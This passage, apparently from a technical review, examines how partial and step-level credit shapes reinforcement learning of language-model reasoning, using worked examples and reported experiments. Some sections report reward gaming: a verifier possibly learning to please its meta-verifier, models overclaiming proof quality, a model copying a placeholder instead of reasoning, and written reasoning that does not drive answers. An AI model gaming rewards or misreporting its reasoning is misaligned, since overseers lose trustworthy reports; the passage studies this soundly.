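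## Can partial credit mislead even when it is accurate?

Palandye and colleagues scored steps with a program, which avoids most of the mistakes that learned critics make. But partial credit can slow training even when every score is right. If partly correct responses are common and fully correct ones are rare, rewarding both can teach the model to keep producing partly correct ones.

### The pull of common, mediocre answers

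Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trace this problem to the way the policy gradient changes probabilities. A language model gives every possible output a score, called a logit, and outputs with higher logits are more probable. In the simplest case, where training on one output does not affect the logits of others, the average update pushes an output's logit by

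π(y) · A(y)

where π(y) is the probability of output y and A(y) is its reward minus the model's current average reward. An output that the model rarely writes gets only a small push, however good it is.

Suppose a model writes a partly correct output with probability 0.3 and a fully correct one with probability 0.01, and its other outputs get no reward. If the partly correct output gets 0.5 and the fully correct one gets 1, the average reward is 0.16. If only the fully correct output is rewarded, the average is 0.01.

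| Output | Advantage with partial credit | Push | Advantage with all-or-nothing reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly correct | +0.34 | +0.102 | −0.01 | −0.003 |
| Fully correct | +0.84 | +0.0084 | +0.99 | +0.0099 |

With partial credit, the partly correct output gets a push 12 times as large as the fully correct output's. An output's probability rises only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average push, so the fully correct output may even become less likely. If there are 69 worthless outputs with a probability of 0.01 each, the average is about +0.03, well above the fully correct output's push of +0.0084. Reducing the partial credit helps only if the cut is drastic, because in this example the partly correct output gets the larger push unless its reward is below about 0.06.

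The pull weakens as the partly correct output comes to dominate, but by then the fully correct one may be very rare. If the partly correct output has a probability of 0.99 and the fully correct one 0.001, the push on the fully correct output is only about 0.0005.

Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay training by any length of time. They compare training on the true reward with training on a wrong reward that gives the mediocre output the lowest score. If the best output is rare enough at the start, training reaches it sooner with the wrong reward. The relative delay may be modest, though. If the best output starts with probability q, the time needed grows at least as fast as q^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most as fast as 1/q with the wrong one. These bounds guarantee only that the ratio of the two times grows at least as fast as q^(−1/13), which roughly triples when the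 best output becomes a million times rarer.

The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, exact average updates and outputs that have nothing in common. It assumes the model already strongly favours the mediocre output. If that output earns a reward of 0.5, its starting probability must be about 0.95, so the proof does not cover the example above. However, Shang and colleagues also ran simulations in which the mediocre output started with a probability of 0.5 and the best one with 0.05 to 0.15. The model still concentrated on the mediocre output first and stalled there, and it stalled for longer when the best output was rarer.

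### An experiment with two instructions

They tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with 96 responses per prompt. Every prompt ended with the same two instructions. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

In one pair of instructions, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One instruction was noticeably easier for the model at the start, and with partial credit the model learned only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The model therefore learned about one instruction per run on average under either reward, but it learned to follow both only under the all-or-nothing reward. A developer who can repeat failed runs might reasonably prefer the all-or-nothing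 reward.

In another pair, the response had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model started out about equally likely to follow either instruction, and both rewards worked well. Two other language models gave similar results.

These experiments show what can happen but not how often, because Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of instructions and reported those they considered representative. They also report exceptions in which the model quickly learned two instructions of unequal difficulty with partial credit. In one of these cases, the all-or-nothing reward failed.

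### When a partial answer leads to the full one

Starting with a verb barely helps a model put its words in alphabetical order. In the counting problem, however, response D requires the same three correct counts that appear in response A. Because the two responses overlap so much, training on one also affects the other.

Suppose half of the push on each output in the example above carries over to the other. With partial credit, the fully correct output gets 0.0084 + 0.5 × 0.102 = 0.059, enough for its probability to rise. With the all-or-nothing reward, it gets 0.0099 − 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.008, so the carryover turns partial credit from a hindrance into a large advantage.

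Shang and colleagues also prove a version of this. If the two outputs are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre one does no harm, and withholding the reward can prevent the model from ever strongly favouring the best one. If making one output more likely makes the other less likely, partial credit can prevent the model from reaching the best output.

Whether rewarding a partly correct response helps training depends on the response's method as well as on how much of it is right. A model asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 could correctly count 23 up to 50, then double this to get 46 instead of 47. Most of the work is valid, but rewarding it would encourage a method that gives the wrong answer.

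The theory concerns rewards for whole outputs, and Shang and colleagues leave step rewards to future work. A method such as VPPO, which credits a correct prefix but penalises what follows, should be less prone to the trap because it does not reinforce the whole mediocre response. It can still reinforce correct opening steps that make no progress towards a solution.

### Step rewards that cancel out

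Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the reward-shaping theorem that Zhang and colleagues later used to justify conditional rewards. It concerns rewards for changes in a potential, Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number. Without discounting of later rewards, the added reward for a step is

Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

When these rewards are summed over a response, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the last potential minus the first. All responses to a problem start from the same state, so if they also all end with a potential of 0, the added rewards have the same total for every response and cannot make a worse response score higher than a better one.

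Suppose the potential in the counting problem starts at 0, rises by 0.25 with each correct count and returns to 0 at the end. Response A gets +0.25 three times and then −0.75, for a total of 0. Response D also gets +0.25 three times, then +0.25 at the end (1 for the right answer minus 0.75), for a total of 1. An outcome reward alone would give the same totals.

According to Ng and colleagues, some well-known failures of added rewards come from breaking this rule. In one case from the 1990s, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. If the rewards had been changes in a potential, the cyclist would have lost as much reward riding away as it gained riding back. Under the same rule, a padding remark would earn no added reward if it left the potential unchanged.

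Under this rule, the correct counts in response A get no positive credit. Training usually adds all later rewards to a step's own, so the four steps get 0, −0.25, −0.50 and −0.75, and the potential acts only as a baseline. To give the counts positive credit, a method has to credit each step with its own reward alone. VinePPO does this with the model's value as the potential. Its credits for A in the earlier example add up to −0.60, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.60. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, recommends a similar potential, the value of the best policy.

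A developer might instead let failed responses keep their partial credit, so that A ends with 0.75 and a right answer still earns 1 in total. This removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose a cautious approach always gets the three counts right but never the answer, while a bolder one gets the answer 60% of the time and otherwise scores 0. The cautious approach averages 0.75 and the bolder one 0.60, so training favours the approach that never gets the answer, even though every count was scored correctly.

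### Credit for each result reached

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets failed responses keep their credit but is meant to leave the best policy unchanged. A language model turns a reference solution into a list of intermediate results, or reasoning points, and records which points depend on which. During training, a second model checks which points the response has reached by the end of each segment, and the segment earns 1 for each new point.

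Reaching a point also earns credit for the points it depends on, so a model that finds the right answer by another route should earn every point at once. The table applies the method to the counting problem, with the points 33, 20, 6 and 47 and one step per segment.

| Response | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
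| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The method gives A more credit than B and puts the credit in the right places in both. The false counts in response C, 34 and 7, earn nothing directly, but C gets the same total as D because its answer is right. The checking model is told to judge whether a result is correct, "not whether the reasoning that led to it was sound", so an intermediate result reached by luck also earns full credit. In most of their experiments, Fu and colleagues also add the outcome reward to every segment, which would reward C's two false counts.

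They prove that the best policies are the same as with an outcome reward, provided that some policy reaches the right answer with certainty. No response can earn more than the full number of points, and only a right answer guarantees that number, so no policy can outscore one that always succeeds. If no such policy exists, the best policies may differ. The cautious approach would earn 3 points every time, while the bold one would average 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

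Practice also departs from the proof in other ways. The instructions for building the list of dependencies tell the model not to let a final answer replace specific derivations. In the accompanying example, the right answer accounts for at most nine of the ten points, so a correct solution by another route could miss full credit. Limits on response length can also make guaranteed success impossible, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on real mathematics problems ran under such limits. Even when the best policy is the right one, training may not find it quickly. In the trap that Shang and colleagues describe, for example, partial credit does not change which output is best.

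### How much clearer the signal becomes

The main theoretical advantage of the method is a clearer training signal. Fu and colleagues calculate the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update divided by its random variation between samples. The number of samples needed for a reliable update grows with the inverse square of this ratio. In their model, a task has n points, and the policy reaches each point with probability p once it has reached the points on which that point depends. The last column below assumes p = 0.8 and shows only how the ratio scales.

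| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio scales as | Samples needed when n doubles from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | p^(n/2) | About 9 times as many |
| Share of points reached, same credit for all steps | 1/√n | Twice as many |
| Each step's own points, steps independent | √n | Half as many |
| Each step's own points, each step needs the last | Constant | About the same |

The outcome reward deteriorates exponentially because any failure removes all credit. Rewarding the share of points earned avoids this, but each step's credit then depends on whether all the other steps succeed. The analysis assumes that the checker recognises every point correctly and that every point contributes to the solution, so it does not cover the mediocre dead ends that cause the trap.

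Experiments on synthetic word problems showed a similar pattern. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's success rate after training with different rewards, by the number of operations in each problem.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
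| Points, same credit for all segments | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credit for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Crediting each segment did slightly worse than the outcome reward on the shortest problems but doubled the success rate on the longest. The low scores for rewarding correctness are weak evidence against process rewards, because the judge was given each segment without the text before it and could easily have misjudged it.

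With the points alone and no added outcome reward, the success rate on the longest problems was only 6.3%. Fu and colleagues explain that the outcome reward teaches the model to format its answers and finish within the length limit. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removed most of the gain, leaving a success rate of 7.1%. VPPO also omits this division.

### Problems the model almost never solves

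A harder test used 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 16 attempts, but had solved at least once when given the first ten paragraphs of a reference solution. Fu and colleagues trained on these problems with responses of at most 4,096 tokens, then allowed 16,384 in the evaluation. The comparison method POPE begins some training attempts from the opening of the reference solution.

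| Training | Success rate, one attempt | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Correctness of each segment | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Points, without credit for skipped points | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Points | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The outcome reward achieved nothing because in nearly every group, all the responses were wrong. Only about 0.2% of responses gave the model anything to learn from under the outcome reward, compared with about 95% under the points. Here the points worked without an added outcome reward. Success rates were still low, and the evaluation appears to use the training problems, so the result is weak evidence about performance on new problems.

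It is also unclear how much credit for skipped points contributes. When training responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, the success rate was 3.9% with this credit and 4.1% without it, even though one would expect the credit to matter more with longer responses, because the model then sometimes reaches the final answer. The model trained at this length tended to guess an answer and stop early, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the pressure to finish within the limit.

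The advantage mostly disappeared when a model was trained on problems it could sometimes solve. Another 4-billion-parameter model, trained on problems it had solved in 16% of attempts, scored 45.9% on held-out problems with the points and 44.1% with the outcome reward. On the 2025 AIME, it did worse with the points, scoring 53.5% against 56.0%.

### Close answers

A cheaper kind of partial credit ignores the steps altogether. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, want to reward responses that set up a problem correctly and slip in the final arithmetic, but they measure only how close the final number is:

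credit = 1 / (1 + |answer − right answer| / max(|right answer|, 1))

Training multiplies this credit by a fixed weight. For the counting problem, whose answer is 47, the formula gives the following credits.

| Final answer | How the model reached it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Response A, with three correct counts | 0.96 |
| 46 | Response B, with two correct counts | 0.98 |
| 48 | A guess without any working | 0.98 |
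| 470 | A fully correct solution with an extra digit in the answer | 0.10 |
| 0 | No attempt at the problem | 0.50 |

The formula measures distance accurately, but distance is almost no evidence of how good the reasoning was. B earns more than A even though its error came earlier, and a guess earns as much as B. A model that always answered 0 would get at least 0.5 credit on every problem. The method also doesn't subtract a baseline from this reward, so this part of training makes every wrong response with positive credit more likely.

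Jha and Kumar report that closeness credit raised the share of responses with a meaningful reward from about 49% to 55%. They count a credit above 0.1 as meaningful, and any positive answer less than ten times the right one would earn that much. Only about 12% of wrong responses earned it, so most of the others probably contained no number that the program could read. Their half-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7% to 69.8% on grade-school problems, but closeness credit may have contributed little, because the model also learned from a larger one and was trained with five other new techniques.

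### When partial credit helps

Partial credit is most useful when the model succeeds too rarely for an outcome reward to work. How rare that is depends on how many responses are sampled per problem. If 1% of responses are right, a group of eight contains a right answer only 8% of the time, while a group of 96 does so 62% of the time. The theory of Shang and colleagues assumes exact updates, which are equivalent to unlimited samples, and this favours the all-or-nothing reward. With eight responses per problem, partial credit may be worth the risk of getting stuck.

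Accurate partial credit is less likely to mislead when the credited steps are on a route to the right answer. Intermediate steps from a reference solution are on such a route by design, although the model may be unable to finish from there. A judge that checks only whether steps are valid may also credit steps that don't lead to the answer.

Partial credit should also shrink once the model begins to succeed. Shang and colleagues cite work by Yiyou Sun and others in which a model that almost never succeeded did better when training began with partial rewards and later switched to all-or-nothing ones. SGPO likewise stops giving partial credit after a quarter of its training. If the switch comes after the model has settled on a mediocre answer, the model has few successes to learn from. Restricting partial credit to groups in which every response fails is not enough to prevent this. At a success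 rate of 1%, every response fails in 92% of groups of eight, so partial credit would keep reinforcing the mediocre answer in nearly all groups.

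## Can step credit be tied to something that can be checked?

Some recent methods automatically check the steps as well as the final answer, either by adding intermediate questions with known answers or by having the model write proofs in a formal language. Others train a grader and then check its output, or compare the model with a copy of itself that is given the answer.

### Intermediate questions with known answers

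In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have an outside language model read a reference solution to a hard problem and write four questions of increasing difficulty, ending with the original problem. The model in training sees all four questions and answers them in order in one response, and a program checks each answer. Fu and colleagues also took their reasoning points from a reference solution, but they needed a second model to judge whether a response had reached each point.

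SCRL gives credit only for the unbroken run of correct answers from the start. If a response gets only the third of four questions wrong, its rewards change from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0). Each question builds on the ones before it, so a right answer after a wrong one may be a guess, and rewarding it could teach the model to skip the earlier work. SCRL then normalises the rewards for each question separately and applies the resulting advantage only to the text that answers that question.

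The counting problem splits into questions about the multiples of 3, the multiples of 5, the multiples of 15 and the total. Response C gets the multiples of 5 and the total right, but it fails the first question, so all its rewards become 0.

| Response | Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 5 | Multiples of 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1 | −0.58 |
| B | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1 | −0.58 |
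| C | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1 | −0.58 |
| D | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1 | +1.73 |

The correct counts in A and B now earn positive credit, and C's two rounding errors are no longer lucky steps. But the rule penalises C's correct count of 20 as heavily as its false 34. It also covers only half of the training responses. The other half answer only the original problem and receive an ordinary outcome reward, so C would still earn full credit there.

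On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored an average of 35.0% after training with SCRL and 30.9% after GRPO. The gains were smaller for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (38.3% against 36.4%) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model (16.4% against 15.7%). Another comparison, on five of the benchmarks, separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the credit.

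| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the original problems | 40.3% |
| Subproblems shown, credit for the final answer only | 43.9% |
| Subproblems shown, credit for every right answer | 41.9% |
| Subproblems shown, credit for the unbroken run | 44.2% |

Showing the subproblems accounts for 3.6 of the 3.9 points gained, while crediting the answers to them adds only 0.3. Crediting every right answer did worse than crediting no intermediate answers. So the unbroken-run rule seems important if intermediate answers earn credit, but the case for crediting them at all is weak. The subproblems may help mostly by outlining the solution.

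A subproblem's answer can also be right by luck, as one of the paper's own examples of a successful response shows. In a problem about a ball that bounces 2,009 times inside a triangle, one subproblem asks how many pairs of non-negative integers that add up to 1,006 share a factor greater than 1. This amounts to counting the numbers from 0 to 1,006 that are divisible by 2 or 503. The response correctly finds 504 multiples of 2, but it finds two multiples of 503 when there are three (0, 503 and 1,006), and one multiple of both when there are two. The two miscounts cancel, as they do in response C, because the response's sum, 504 + 2 − 1, and the correct sum, 504 + 3 − 2, both equal 505.

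The questions can be faulty. The first subproblem in the same example asks for a formula for the number of bounces, and the text of the second reveals it as 2(a + b) − 3. But if a and b mean what the first question literally says, the formula should be 2a + b − 3. A model that worked this out would fail the first question and lose credit for everything after it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a badly written question can block credit for later progress.

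### Steps that a proof assistant accepts

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. A proof in Lean consists largely of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Mistakes can't cancel out in a proof that Lean accepts, so a formal version of response C would fail at the claim that there are 34 multiples of 3.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean's error messages to set step rewards. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic earns 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error earns −0.05, and each one from the error onwards −0.1. Training subtracts the group's success rate from these rewards and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the tactic, so it largely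 determines what the model tries next.

Correct steps in a failed proof gain very little from this. If half of the proofs in a group succeed, the first token of a sound tactic in a failed proof gets −1 − 0.05 − 0.5 = −1.55, and the first token of a faulty tactic gets −1.60. Lean checks the tactic exactly, but the result changes the penalty by only about 3%. When every proof in the group fails, sound and faulty tactics both still get a penalty.

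The table shows the share of theorems that a 7-billion-parameter model proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F consists mostly of competition problems and ProofNet of undergraduate mathematics.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic rewards, same penalty for sound and faulty tactics | 58.7% | 18.1% |
| Tactic rewards, smaller penalty for sound tactics | 59.2% | 19.0% |

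On MiniF2F, most of the improvement over the outcome reward remains when training ignores which tactics were sound. With 32 attempts, ignoring soundness gave a slightly better result on MiniF2F but a worse one on ProofNet. The extra weight on the first token may matter more than soundness, because spreading the tactic rewards over all tokens lowered the MiniF2F result from 59.2% to 57.8%.

Lean also doesn't check whether a tactic is useful. Kim and Yun count a tactic as verified if it causes no error, even if it doesn't help complete the proof. A sound tactic can replace the current goal with a harder one, or with a false one that no later step can prove. Lean therefore rules out invalid steps but not dead ends, which limit the value of correct prefixes.

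### Formal proofs beside ordinary reasoning

Most reasoning models write in ordinary language, and verifying a formal proof does not verify the prose next to it. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to follow its written reasoning with a complete Lean proof. About 14% of these proofs earned the reward on one set of logic problems, and about 4% on another. The proofs that compiled were typically a single automated command with little connection to the written reasoning. The model's answers and reasoning both ended up worse than after training that rewarded only final answers.

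*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more structured version. Each problem gives some premises and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown. Both the premises and the statement are also given in Lean. The response has a section for each possible answer, with reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict. The sections for "true" and "false" can also contain a Lean proof.

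The whole response earns a reward for the right answer and the right format. Each section can also earn rewards of its own:

- for a verdict that matches the known answer
- for a proof that Lean accepts, except in the "unknown" section
- for a verdict that agrees with the final answer and with the result of the proof check

Training normalises each section's total against the same section in other responses and adds it to the advantage of that section's tokens only.

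Suppose the statement is true and the model guesses "true" but writes a faulty proof. Its "true" section loses the proof and agreement rewards but keeps the verdict reward. If the right answer is "unknown", no proof exists in either direction, so a lucky guess can earn every available reward without Lean confirming anything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof does not show that a statement is unprovable, that nothing verifies each step of the prose, and that the Lean translation may not match the original problem.

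VeriLogic averaged 96.5% on six logic benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 92.7% for GRPO. Most of that lead comes from repairs at test time, when the model can revise a failed proof up to three times using Lean's error messages.

| Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems, no training | 80.7% |
| Problems with a Lean translation, no training | 90.0% |
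| GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| GRPO with real rewards | 92.7% |
| Added credit for each section | 93.7% |
| Added repairs at test time (full VeriLogic) | 96.5% |

Credit for each section added one percentage point, or roughly 16 more correct answers on the 1,700 test questions. Random rewards produced about 70% of GRPO's improvement, so a difference of one point is hard to interpret. The evidence that misplaced credit lowers accuracy is much stronger. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when the credit for the "true" and "false" sections was swapped, and it was 90.8% when each section's credit was spread over the whole response, also below GRPO alone.

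### Checking the grader

Proofs in ordinary language have no final number to compare, so a grader has to supply the reward. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and then score the proof. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and an expert's.

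A verifier can still earn this reward if it gives a flawed proof the right score but justifies it with a fault that doesn't exist. Experts therefore rated the verifier's criticisms too, and the researchers used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that judges whether the faults are real and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this judgement raised the average quality of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write criticisms that this particular model accepts.

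The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work in the same format. Its reward is

0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score) · (quality of its self-assessment)

The table shows what a proof can earn if the self-assessment is accurate and if it wrongly claims that the proof is perfect.

| Proof score | Accurate self-assessment | Claim of a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
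| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Partly correct proofs and admissions of failure therefore earn partial credit, but the credit applies to the whole response. If the best proof in a group scores 0.5, GRPO makes that proof's gaps and errors more likely along with its sound steps, much as SGPO does.

As the proof writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. For each new proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses, and repeated meta-verification decides by majority whether each criticism holds. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no criticism is confirmed, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

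Running more analyses catches more errors, but only errors that the verifier can sometimes detect. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding an error, 16 independent analyses will all miss it only about 3% of the time. If the verifier can never detect the error, the proof gets a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept the same error.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to expert graders. It did so by searching through a pool of 64 proofs per problem, with 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. These results are good evidence that a trained grader can guide a model to correct proofs, but they don't isolate the effect of giving half marks.

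Labels from Lean don't depend on the verifier's own judgement. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs that paired each sentence with a Lean tactic. The models did not see Lean's output, so they could not correct their mistakes. The first tactic to fail marked the first error, unless another model call attributed the failure to Lean's syntax rather than the mathematics. This produced about 152,000 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators. The verifier trained on these labels reads only the prose.

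With the same amount of training, using these labels instead of PRM800K raised a 4-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on IMO-level proofs from 57.0% to 66.4% (averaging its accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs), but lowered its F1 score on ProcessBench from 83.0 to 74.9. The verifier trained on PRM800K accepted about 79% of the IMO-level proofs, although only 30% were correct. Agrawal and colleagues found the same leniency in PRMs.

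Lean's labels seem to err in the opposite direction, marking sound steps as faulty. A separate Claude model examined 30 steps labelled faulty from each of the two most common categories of mathematical error and judged 13 in each to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that the Lean version of such a step often failed for purely formal reasons. The same model disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct. If a verifier reproduced these errors and supplied training rewards, it would more often deny credit to a valid step than give it to a lucky one. The researchers propose using a verifier to supply rewards but have not tested it.

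### Comparison with a copy that knows the answer

Another source of step credit is the model's own reaction to learning the answer. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability of every token in a finished response twice, once with the problem alone and once with extra information, such as the right answer. Their method, RLSD, combines the two probabilities with the response's GRPO advantage, A:

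Δₜ = log P_informed(yₜ) − log P_uninformed(yₜ)

wₜ = exp(sign(A) · Δₜ)

Âₜ = A · (1 − λ + λ · clip(wₜ, 0.8, 1.2))

Here yₜ is the token, λ sets how much the comparison counts, and clip keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2. Tokens that are more likely under the informed copy get more credit in a successful response, and tokens that are less likely under it get a larger penalty in a failed one. The weight is always positive, so the outcome alone determines whether a token gains or loses credit.

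Under certain assumptions, the ratio of the two probabilities is the factor by which the token multiplies the model's own estimate of the probability that the response fits the extra information. If that information is the final answer and the model's estimates are accurate, this factor is the value after the token divided by the value before it, so the ratio measures relative progress. The table applies the formula to response A with the values assumed earlier and λ = 0.5, treating each step as one token.

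| Step of response A | GRPO | RLSD | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | −1 | −0.93 | +0.10 |
| 20 | −1 | −0.97 | +0.05 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.90 | +0.20 |
| 49 | −1 | −1.10 | −0.95 |

RLSD puts the largest penalty on the mistake, but it still penalises the three correct counts nearly as much as GRPO does. It also raises the credit for the lucky step in response C from +1 to +1.10. After 34 and 20, the false 7 raises the chance of reaching 47 from 0.2 to 1, so a copy of the model that is given the answer is five times as likely to write the 7 as one that isn't.

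On five benchmarks of reasoning about images, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% before training, 53.9% after training with GRPO and 56.2% with RLSD. RLSD's gain over GRPO is surprisingly large. Because λ fell from 0.5 to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps, the comparison changed a token's credit by at most 10% during those steps and not at all afterwards. Early differences can affect the rest of a run, but results from one model are not enough to show that better credit caused the gain.

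Yang and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its informed copy directly, without using the outcome. Accuracy peaked within 20 training steps and then declined. The model's answers increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it did not have, because the copy it imitated had been given one.

RLSD avoids direct imitation, but it could still reward resemblance to one solution if the copy were given a full solution instead of just the answer. Suppose the reference solution to the counting problem counts the multiples of 3 and 5, while a response counts the 53 integers divisible by neither and subtracts that number from 100. Both methods are valid, but the informed copy would probably assign a low probability to the response's first steps. Those steps would then receive less credit if the response succeeded and a larger penalty if it failed. InT, by contrast, uses a reference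 solution only to find and correct the first error. The RLSD experiments did not test this risk because the copy was given only the final answer.

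## Do the written steps show what produced the answer?

Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that the model used it to reach its answer. Step credit depends on both. Training on a step changes how likely the model is to write that text, which improves the answer only if the answer depends on the text.

Suppose a model can solve the counting problem internally and answers 47 with probability 0.9 even when it writes nothing first. A judge that checks whether each step is valid would still reward all four steps of response D, though they had little effect on the answer. It would also penalise the false 34 and 7 in response C. The model might then learn to write 33 and 6 without changing how it counts. Rewards for progress are less prone to this problem because the chance of success would be about 0.9 before and after most steps, so those steps would earn little.

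### Measuring whether a model uses its reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether training on final answers makes models rely on what they write. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after k tokens and makes the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability of the model's original answer at that point, and p_T the probability after all T tokens, then

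CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when they are equal and 0.69 when one is 0 and the other is 1. The table applies the formula to response D, treating each step as one token.

**Illustration: probability of answering 47 if the reasoning stops after each step**

| Model | 33 | 20 | 6 | 47 | CIR |
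|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer without the working | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Needs the working | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.36 |

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. A program deletes the final answer from the text. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

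Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. Response C could score well on both, because any reader would get 47 from 34 + 20 − 7, and a model that depends on its written steps would get 47 only from those numbers.

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatically checked answers. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell during training on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions instead of writing out its reasoning.

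They then trained the Qwen model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this model was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason had an 18-point advantage. The model therefore doesn't seem to need its reasoning on tasks with low scores. But low scores don't show that the model settled the whole answer in advance, because some answers are long outputs such as matrices, and it could do part of the work while writing them.

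CIR and SR both rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, where CIR went from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The MATH result matters more for partial credit than the puzzle results do, because most methods for crediting steps train on difficult mathematics.

### Teaching the model to reason first

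On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first used supervised training on a few worked solutions by o3-mini, a stronger model. They trained the model only on the reasoning, not the final answers, and then ran the usual training with outcome rewards.

| Worked solutions | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
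| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy reached about 30% without the worked solutions and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of them. The model had apparently lacked a useful method to write out, and outcome rewards alone had not led it to one. On a matrix task, for example, it had restated the instructions in general terms, but after supervised training it wrote out the matrix after each operation.

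Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward also raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and that score rose too.

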